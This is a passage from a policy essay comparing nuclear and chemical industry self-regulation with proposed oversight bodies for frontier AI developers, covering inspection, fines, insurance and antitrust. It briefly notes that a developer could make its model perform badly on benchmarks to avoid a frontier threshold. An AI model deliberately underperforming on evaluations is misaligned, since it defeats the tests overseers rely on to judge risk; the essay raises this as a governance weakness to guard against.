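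Peach Bottom is therefore good evidence that an industry can help to remove bad managers once a regulator has closed their plant. It doesn't show that embarrassment alone is enough, since INPO had been criticising the company for years without much result. Like INPO before the plant was closed in March 1987, an AI industry body without a regulator's backing could criticise a developer but would have little effect.

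### Whether the reactors became safer

American reactors became more reliable. Their average capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces in a year as a share of what it would produce running constantly at full power, rose from less than 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became less likely after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had performed worst. INPO's own index of performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004, and no American plant has had another major accident.

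The clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, says an NRC commissioner stated in 1985 that the agency had put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. If that estimate was right and safety didn't improve afterwards, the industry had about an even chance of going twenty years without a severe accident, and about a one-in-four chance of going forty.

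Unplanned shutdowns are better evidence because they happen often. But they were already becoming rarer at each plant as its staff gained experience, so INPO can take credit only for how much the decline sped up after 1979. Some of the worst plants may also have had bad luck before 1979 and would have improved without INPO. The capacity factor is the least useful figure here, because a plant that keeps running with a dangerous fault will have a high capacity factor until the fault causes a breakdown.

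Several other things changed during the same decades:

- **Regulation.** The NRC changed its own oversight after the accident.
- **Ownership.** The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, and the bigger operators spread common procedures across their plants.
- **Pay for output.** From 1988, for example, California fixed the price of electricity from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running cost, so the owner earned more by keeping the plant going. Wholesale markets later had a similar effect elsewhere.

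INPO's effect is hard to separate from these because every American operator joined, leaving no similar group of non-members to compare them with. Taylor and Wolak call INPO a major factor, which seems plausible, but they don't estimate how much of the improvement it caused.

Davis-Besse, where operators had once met the same problem as at Three Mile Island, also shows that both peer inspection and the government regulator behind it could fail. In the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors were so worried about corrosion there that they prepared an emergency order to close the plant. The inspector general found that senior officials held off partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The following February, workers discovered that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel of the reactor vessel. Two decades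 of peer inspection hadn't prevented the damage.

### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The American chemical industry already had a bad reputation, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, though those who lived within a few miles of a plant did.

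In October 1989 the chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations regulate their members' environmental conduct only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes required certain practices but set no performance targets. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove,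 but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for doing badly.

AI developers' safety frameworks, with their self-chosen thresholds, have much in common with these codes.

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care made companies cleaner. They could do this because most chemical companies never joined, and because federal law makes factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The number of members in the sample rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They measured each company's progress as follows:

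1. Weight every chemical by how dangerous it is. A pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. Predict how much a factory of a given size in a given line of business would emit that year, and score each factory by how far it is above or below the prediction.
3. Average the scores of a company's factories, giving larger ones more weight, and calculate how much the average improves from one year to the next.

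Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the typical yearly variation in a company's progress. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but that test is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it didn't make them better.

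Pollution from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that stayed out.

Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and business were also more likely to join. They may have joined because belonging to the same programme as cleaner companies made them look more responsible. But members may instead have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier, just as thorough testing can make an AI model look more dangerous than its rivals.

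### How the industry calmed its investors

Responsible Care did achieve something. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They calculated abnormal returns over the next five days for other companies with chemical operations, 735 in all.

Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, roughly as much as it cost the company responsible. After the programme began, the loss was negligible. An accident now did less harm to other companies if the company responsible was a member. Joining didn't shield a company from accidents elsewhere, so companies could benefit without joining.

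Since members weren't cleaning up any faster, Barnett and King think better communication explains the change. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, spent millions on advertising and helped one another respond to emergencies. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. But Barnett and King didn't measure communication directly. Their comparison over time also relies on few early accidents. Roughly four, or about 4% of their observations, come from before Bhopal, and sixteen, or about 17%, come from the years in between. They did test whether the memory of Bhopal was simply fading and found no sign of it.

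Investors may be right to stop panicking over small accidents once they understand an industry better. But the shared loss also gave chemical companies a reason to care about one another's safety. A programme that reduces that loss without reducing the danger weakens the reputational bond. AI developers could weaken theirs in the same way by giving journalists tours of their safety teams and agreeing on how to explain incidents. A fall in public alarm would then be a bad measure of whether the programme was working.

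### What outside auditors added

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to obtain certification from outside auditors. This should have fixed one of the faults that King and Lenox had identified. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported in a draft that certification had reduced members' emissions relative to those of other plants. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on average.

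Accidents didn't clearly become rarer or milder either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect from certification. Serious accidents are uncommon, so certification could have helped by an amount too small to detect in the data.

Andrew King, who co-wrote both of the earlier studies, is more hopeful. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says his research helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also argues that successful programmes need impartial checks and outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that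 members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a figure for non-members, we can't tell whether the programme contributed to this cut.

The results may be disappointing because the auditors certify a company's management system, and a company can have excellent paperwork and an old, leaky factory. INPO's inspectors also read procedures, but they watch the staff at work and check the equipment, and a bad result has consequences. AI developers that invite auditors to confirm that they followed their own safety frameworks may get an inspection like the chemical industry's.

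### Why nuclear power had the easier job

King and Lenox list some reasons INPO might have succeeded where Responsible Care didn't. It had fewer members, regulation had reduced the competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Frontier AI also has few developers, but regulation hasn't reduced the competition between them, and they have no regulator like the NRC.

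The lack of competition among utilities may matter most. When INPO began, a typical utility was a local monopoly whose prices the government set. It could charge its customers for any safety spending that the regulator considered prudent. In the terms of the bond condition, a utility saved almost nothing by being careless and gained nothing by being first. INPO mostly had to overcome complacency, and embarrassment is a sensible remedy for that. An AI developer, however, may understand the danger well and still release a model early because it would lose too much ground to competitors by waiting.

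Taylor and Wolak worried that nuclear power was losing this advantage. When they wrote, wholesale electricity usually sold for $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour, but in Texas the price reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. A reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, so its owner could make as much profit in one peak hour as in about 75 ordinary hours, which is a strong reason to put off a safety shutdown until the next day. For a frontier developer, the weeks before a rival's launch are like these peak hours, except that they happen several times a year.

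Competition also makes it harder to share what inspectors find. A utility could lend an engineer to inspect a plant in another state because the two companies weren't competing for the same customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see research that OpenAI would want. Outside evaluators avoid part of this problem, but few of them have trained a frontier model, whereas INPO's teams included people who had run reactors. Antitrust law also often restricts how far rivals can penalise one another for breaking a joint agreement.

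Reactors are also easier to inspect because they change slowly. American plants were less alike than France's standardized ones, but many will run for almost 60 years, so a lesson about a faulty valve stays useful for decades. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026 and began releasing its next flagship model in September. An inspector who came every two years would miss whole generations of models. Inspecting how a developer trains, tests and monitors its models would make more sense, because those practices change more slowly. INPO already does something similar when it grades a plant's management.

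AI developers can also lose customers to foreign rivals, which American nuclear utilities could not. A French reactor couldn't take Philadelphia Electric's customers if Peach Bottom closed, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek could take some of OpenAI's. Still, the nuclear industry extended its system abroad. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, operators from many countries, including the Soviet Union, founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which also uses peer review. They could cooperate partly because an accident anywhere threatens them all. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan, for example, several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power. Chinese and American AI developers might share that fear after a sufficiently bad accident, but they would still be competing for customers.

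INPO is also backed by a federal regulator, the NRC, which can close a plant and had about 4,000 employees and a $1 billion budget when Taylor and Wolak wrote. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. California can sue a frontier developer that breaks its published framework, but no federal agency has to approve a model before its release. The Davis-Besse case suggests that even a regulator with the power to close plants may hesitate to act, and a government that favours fast AI development would probably hesitate longer.

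Governments may also find AI harder to shut down than nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks feel less pressure to police one another because everybody thinks the economy needs banks. AI seems to be becoming similarly necessary, as companies build models into systems they can't operate without. As AI becomes more indispensable, its developers have less reason to fear that one accident will shut them all down.

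There is still a good case for learning from INPO. INPO is a working example of a body that judges credence qualities on behalf of people who can't. Its members are competitors for prestige if not for customers, and the heads of AI companies are hardly less proud than the heads of utilities. There are also only five main developers, so one meeting could include them all. But a bottom grade stings because the audience is fair-minded, and a chief executive who came last out of five could dismiss the result as a rival's manoeuvre. (Musk has sued OpenAI, so this isn't far-fetched.)

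Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few firms and the potential for disaster, but its competition and weak penalties are closer to those of the chemical industry. If the developers founded a programme without changing the competition or the penalties, I would expect it to turn out like Responsible Care.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted action | Three Mile Island; INPO followed within nine months | Bhopal; Responsible Care followed after almost five years | A series of incidents, none on the scale of Bhopal |
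| Membership | Every US operator | 160 of about 1,500 companies in 1996 | No shared inspection programme; five main developers |
| Competition for customers | Very little at first | Direct | Direct, with large gains from launching first |
| Foreign rivals | Can't take a local utility's customers | Can sell competing products | Can sell competing models |
| How similar and stable the technology is | Designs vary, but plants run for decades | Many different products and processes | Similar kinds of model, replaced within months |
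| Willingness to share | Utilities lend one another inspectors | Some sharing of methods and emergency help | Close guarding of research and model designs |
| Inspection | Teams with peers, about every two years | Self-assessment; outside certification from 2005 | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, on negotiated terms |
| Penalties from the industry | Bad grades before peers, dearer insurance, pressure to replace managers | Gentle pressure; no expulsions in the first decade | None |
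| Government backstop | A regulator that can close plants | Environmental regulators, with no formal role in the programme | State law and lawsuits; no federal approval of models |
| Evidence of results | Fewer unplanned shutdowns, but no comparison group | No faster cuts in pollution; less harm to rivals' share prices | Too early to tell |

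## How frontier developers could police one another

The founders of a self-regulatory body for AI would have to decide who must join, who writes the rules, who inspects, what happens to a developer that fails, who pays, and who steps in if the body doesn't do its job. By December 2026 the industry had a working association, a signed accord and a plan for something stronger.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

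Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, but xAI did not. The Forum publishes reports on how to test for dangerous capabilities, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The nuclear industry lacked such a channel when nobody passed on the lesson of Davis-Besse. But the Forum has no inspectors and can't fine anyone, so members face no penalty for ignoring a warning.

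The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more specific about what each company should do. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
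2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and oversees the repairs.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method. The six companies could therefore hire different auditors who measure different things.

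The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December it met the signatories and announced dates, which CNA lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date.

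The dates are an improvement because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. Judging whether the auditor is looking at the right things will be harder. The companies promised to monitor their models around "critical areas", but nobody had fully defined these, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). A company could therefore meet the first deadline before anyone has decided what its auditor should check.

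On 4 December, King Charles presented another set of voluntary principles, the Dumfries House Principles, to executives from several AI companies. One principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles were not designed to shape future regulation.

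### The planned Standards Authority

The most ambitious plan came in July from Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and now chairs it. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body with federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry. Independent experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough.

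OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing such a body before Amodei published his essay on slowing down, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

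Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest account of SAFA's intended work. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define how the companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice. Defining the commitments could be the most useful of these jobs. For example, a shared definition of a frontier model would have settled whether OpenAI broke a promise by releasing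 GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

Meta is the most important developer to oppose the idea. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. In other words, he thinks the reputational bond is strong enough without help. (He did sign the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop industry standards.)

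Some news aggregators have described SAFA as formally launched, which would go well beyond what the companies were reportedly planning in September. It's safer to treat SAFA as a plan until it publishes a charter, a list of members and the names of its board.

### Where FINRA gets its force

Hassabis and the three companies took as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Brokerage firms pay for it and help to run it, but it has much more power than an ordinary trade association, for four reasons:

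1. **Firms can't refuse to join.** Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the American public to belong. A firm that resigns has to leave the business.
2. **Firms can't refuse to answer.** FINRA's examiners can demand documents and testimony, and FINRA can throw somebody out of the industry for withholding them.
3. **FINRA can punish.** It can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it.
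4. **The government supervises FINRA.** The SEC approves its rules, hears appeals against its punishments and can discipline FINRA itself.

These powers depend on one another. A firm pays its fine because it would otherwise face expulsion, and it fears expulsion because it can't legally operate without membership. A federal appeals court also treated the government's role as important when it ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

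SAFA would start with almost none of this:

| | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA as planned | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary; six signatories |
| Inspection | Its own examiners, with a right to documents | None | Outside testers; the founders are debating whether SAFA should test too | Each company hires its own auditor |
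| Fines | Yes | No | None announced | No |
| Expulsion | Ends the firm's business with the public | Would cost a member little | None announced | No procedure |
| Government supervision | The SEC | None | None at launch | Officials meet the companies but can't compel them |

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects complaints that FINRA falls short even with all its powers. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, thinks the fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, though SLCG, a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

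### Who has to join

Membership could be voluntary, required by law, or voluntary in theory but too damaging to refuse. A voluntary body is the quickest to set up, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could start one now. But those three already have some of the best records of disclosure, so the body would be missing the developers that need it most. Members would also lose ground to outsiders if they waited 30 days before each release and outsiders didn't.

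A legal requirement solves this, because a month's delay does much less harm to a developer if its rivals must wait too. Kahn notes that a rule for models sold in the United States would also cover foreign developers that want American users. It wouldn't cover a model that a foreign government built for its own army.

Even without a law requiring membership, customers and suppliers could make it costly for a developer to stay out. Governments could buy models only from members, and cloud companies could require membership in their contracts. The companies in America's AI Deployer Council could each decide to ask their suppliers whether they are members. INPO's members stay partly because a nuclear plant outside it would struggle to get insurance.

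The founders also have to define a frontier developer. Hassabis would set a threshold score on a set of benchmarks and exempt developers whose models fall below it. This is better than the White House wording of 2023, which let a company avoid reporting by staying just behind the best model in the industry. But a developer may know how to make its model do badly on a test to stay exempt. Hassabis hopes the label "Frontier Lab" will be prestigious enough that companies want to qualify. That may persuade a start-up looking for investors, but probably not a company in a hurry to launch.

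### Who writes the rules

If the members vote on the rules, how strict those rules are depends heavily on the voting system. Suppose five developers would accept at most 10, 20, 45, 60 and 90 days of testing before a release. They will settle on 10 days if everyone must agree, but could get 45 if a majority is enough. A voluntary body may end up close to 10 in either case, because the reluctant members can threaten to leave.

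Companies can also pack a vote to block a competing product. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit worried that a private fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against approval at its annual meeting, and they won. The Supreme Court later held, in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), that this could violate antitrust law. An AI developer could use a safety standard in the same way, for example to hinder rivals that publish their models' weights.

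An independent board is harder for the industry to fill with allies. FINRA reserves more seats for public governors than for the industry. But *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by three former officials and policy researchers, warns of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest. It proposes dividing the work into three separate functions instead. An organisation that takes no money from AI companies would define "safe" and "tested", the industry would pay for shared testing equipment, and evaluation would be separate from both.

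Funding a standard's definitions from outside the industry is a good idea because they are the cheapest part of the work and the easiest to corrupt. A small group can write a standard for a few million dollars, which a foundation could afford, whereas testing large models requires computing power that only the industry is likely to pay for. The group would still need help from people who have trained frontier models, and most of them work for the developers.

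### Who inspects

Musk has proposed that rival developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals have the skills to test the models and would be motivated to find faults, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate them. Developers would also be reluctant to show a rival anything beyond the finished product.

The government could do the testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluates some models, but members of SAFA's working group think it lacks the resources to test them thoroughly. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job. SAFA's founders are therefore debating whether SAFA should test models alongside CAISI. A body with its own laboratory could compare all the developers by the same method, which six separate auditors can't do. But the Council on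 Foreign Relations article points out that spies will want to break into such a body if it has access to every unreleased model.

The remaining option is to accredit independent evaluators. To stop developers from picking the most lenient ones, SAFA could assign the evaluators itself and pay them from a common fund, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. SAFA would also have to keep its own staff separate from the evaluators. The founders reportedly considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, as a scientific adviser. She is well qualified, but she would be advising the organisation that decides whether to accredit METR.

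A review in the last 30 days before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack. An AI industry body could instead inspect developers' practices year-round, as INPO does with nuclear plants, and reserve the 30 days for testing the finished model.

### What happens to a developer that fails

The mildest penalty is a private report to the chief executive and the board. Publishing the report is harsher, because customers and investors can then react. The body could go further and fine or expel the developer.

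Fines would have to be far larger than FINRA's. Its largest as of 2021 was the $57 million it fined the trading app Robinhood that year. In the basic example of the bond condition, carelessness saves a developer $20 million a year. If inspectors catch it 10% of the time, the fine has to be at least $200 million to remove the profit. If the shortcut also earns the developer $200 million by letting it release its model first, the fine has to be at least $2.2 billion.

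A voluntary body couldn't collect a $2.2 billion fine, because a developer would resign rather than pay more than its membership is worth. If membership is worth $500 million, that is the largest penalty the body can enforce. The main way to strengthen such a body is therefore to make membership worth more.

Expulsion can be a severe penalty if something important depends on membership. In the earlier example, a developer that would lose only a quarter of its business if caught needed a quality premium of $80 million a year to stay careful. If expulsion also meant losing the American market, and that market brought in 60% of its profit, a premium of about $33 million a year would be enough. The body could punish a developer when customers wouldn't, even if the only victims were third parties.

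The body would also need fair procedures, partly because a court might require them. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a dealer in Dallas without telling him why. A developer facing expulsion should know the charge and be able to answer it, and to appeal to someone who doesn't work for its rivals.

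### Who pays

Hassabis wants the industry to provide most of the money, because talent and computing power are expensive. Inspectors may go easy on companies that fund them, but this risk depends more on how the companies pay than on the fact that they pay. A developer that pays for each inspection can threaten to take its money elsewhere, which it couldn't do if it owed a fixed share of its revenue every year.

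Even a small share of revenue would be plenty. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $33 million, nearly half of what METR's donors committed in six months.

A levy on revenue also burdens small companies less than a fixed testing cost does. If testing a model costs every company $50 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million.

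### When insurers can enforce care

Insurers can inspect and punish too, and they have their own money at stake. In the nineteenth century, steam boiler insurers in the United States sent engineers to examine boilers and refused to cover factories with dangerous ones.

Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion, and its chance each year is 2% for a careless developer and 1% for a careful one. An insurer that can tell them apart will charge the careless developer at least $20 million a year and the careful one at least $10 million. The careful developer saves $10 million a year on its premium, so any precautions that cost less than that pay for themselves. But an insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge both the same, perhaps $15 million. Insurance then makes carelessness more attractive, because a developer saves nothing on its premium by being careful and no longer bears the cost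 of an accident.

Trout's paper of December 2025 on insurance and frontier AI examines which of these effects is stronger. Insurance has the most potential to improve safety where companies would otherwise take too little care, because they couldn't pay for the worst accidents or because competition or overconfidence leads them to neglect the risk. All of these apply to frontier developers. Whether insurers would improve safety in practice depends on the kind of risk and how the insurance market is organised. Trout thinks this would need government help, such as a carefully designed requirement to insure against catastrophes, which would encourage a specialised insurer or a mutual owned by the developers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer it owns, because the developer would then be inspecting itself with its own money.

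A mutual would give developers a direct reason to police one another. Suppose an accident does $50 billion of damage. The developer responsible pays the first $10 billion, and five developers, including that one, share the remaining $40 billion equally, so each of the other four would lose $8 billion. If inspections lowered one developer's yearly chance of an accident by a percentage point, they would be worth $80 million a year to each of the others, or $320 million in total, which would pay for many inspectors. The mutual would need them, because the developer responsible would bear only $18 billion of the damage instead of all $50 billion, and so would have less incentive to be careful.

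Ordinary insurers don't seem eager to do this job. Several have asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. Insurers have little data on AI accidents, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. A developer has little reason to insure against harm to strangers unless a court could make it pay for that harm, so insurance works best alongside clear liability.

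### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Most of what SAFA plans to do is fairly safe, but the law becomes a serious obstacle when developers agree to hold back products or penalise outsiders. The table is a rough guide:

| What the developers do together | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods, software vulnerabilities and reports of incidents | Low | Buyers benefit, and no one has to reveal prices or launch dates |
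| Set qualifications for auditors | Low, if any competent auditor can qualify | It becomes riskier if members use it to keep out auditors they dislike |
| Agree on minimum tests before release | Moderate | The tests inform buyers but can delay products and burden small rivals |
| Agree not to deal with non-members | High | It looks like a boycott |
| Agree to pause or slow development | Very high | Competitors are restricting what they offer |

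A safety motive may not do much to protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves. They argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous, and told them to take it to Congress. AI developers who agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

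*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work and the others pause similar work until they have dealt with the problem. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor and let its findings trigger the pause, or obey a law that requires it. Of these four versions, the agreement is the most exposed to antitrust law and the legal requirement the least. A shared auditor might help because a test result, rather than a conversation between chief executives, would trigger the pause, but the developers would still have agreed to stop together.

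Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and that people could see it as "moat digging". Companies can take smaller steps, such as asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. A standards body can also register under a federal law that limits the damages it might owe. The most useful existing law for a pause may be the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors for national defence and protect them from antitrust claims. But the president calls warnings about AI a "hoax" and seems unlikely to sponsor a pause.

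The antitrust problem is another reason for government supervision. FINRA can discipline brokers without much fear of antitrust suits because the SEC oversees it. Without a supervisor, SAFA would take a legal risk each time it imposed a penalty strong enough to matter.

### Who steps in when the body fails

Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a model from the first day, while Hassabis would start with voluntary review (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a body under the SEC, but SAFA's founders eventually planned to start without a supervisor.

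Some laws make developers' promises enforceable. Under California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, the state can seek up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are far smaller than the fines in the example above. The laws probably do more good by forcing developers to report serious incidents and giving prosecutors grounds to investigate, which raises the chance of exposure.

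A developer can also weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version. California allows this as long as the developer publishes the change and its reasons. A law that enforces whatever a company promises may encourage companies to promise less. A self-regulatory body could help if the law required each developer to meet the body's standard instead of its own.

The European Union has stronger tools. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is close to the amount needed for deterrence in the example with a prize for being first. The Commission can also require a developer to take a model off the European market. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply.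 Most of the big American developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### Whether the incumbents would capture it

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that the dispute "is over who writes" the rules, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with those developers, but that doesn't make him wrong. A standards body founded by three of the largest companies in the industry could easily treat their existing practices as all that safety requires.

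Hassabis's proposal gives competitors some protection by exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source developers a voice on the board. This covers most start-ups, but not a company trying to reach the frontier, which is the competitor incumbents have most reason to fear. Standards written by outsiders, fees that rise with revenue, and a right of appeal would protect competitors better. Antitrust enforcers can also be useful critics, even if they are wrong to oppose every waiver.

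Excluding the incumbents to remove their influence would be a mistake, though. They build the most capable models, so a body without them would have little to inspect.

### Whether it would delay real regulation

An industry that regulates itself can argue that legislation is unnecessary. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled companies that cut pollution voluntarily to prevent a stricter law. The companies do just enough that campaigners no longer find lobbying worth the cost. The public can still benefit, because it gets some improvement without the expense of a political fight, but the companies do much less than a law might have required.

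AI developers could end up with more than a delay. Hassabis and Amodei both want national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. If Congress overrode California's law in favour of a voluntary body, developers would no longer have even a weak legal duty.

The best reply is that the alternative to SAFA may be nothing. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the right model but thinks it might be the closest thing available under the current administration. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, generally opposes regulating technology companies but said the idea had merit. A voluntary body could also do work that a later regulator would need, such as developing tests and training inspectors. INPO and the NRC have worked side by side for decades, so self-regulation doesn't have to displace public regulation.

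That reply is convincing only if the voluntary stage ends. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Hassabis says that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests are effective, but he doesn't say who would decide whether they are. The accord's signatories accept that its measures may become law "over time". A firmer version would set a date, such as January 2028, after which no developer could release a frontier model in the United States without passing the body's tests. If the body wasn't ready by then, CAISI would take charge of testing. Developers that wanted to keep their chosen inspectors would then have a reason to make them good enough in time.
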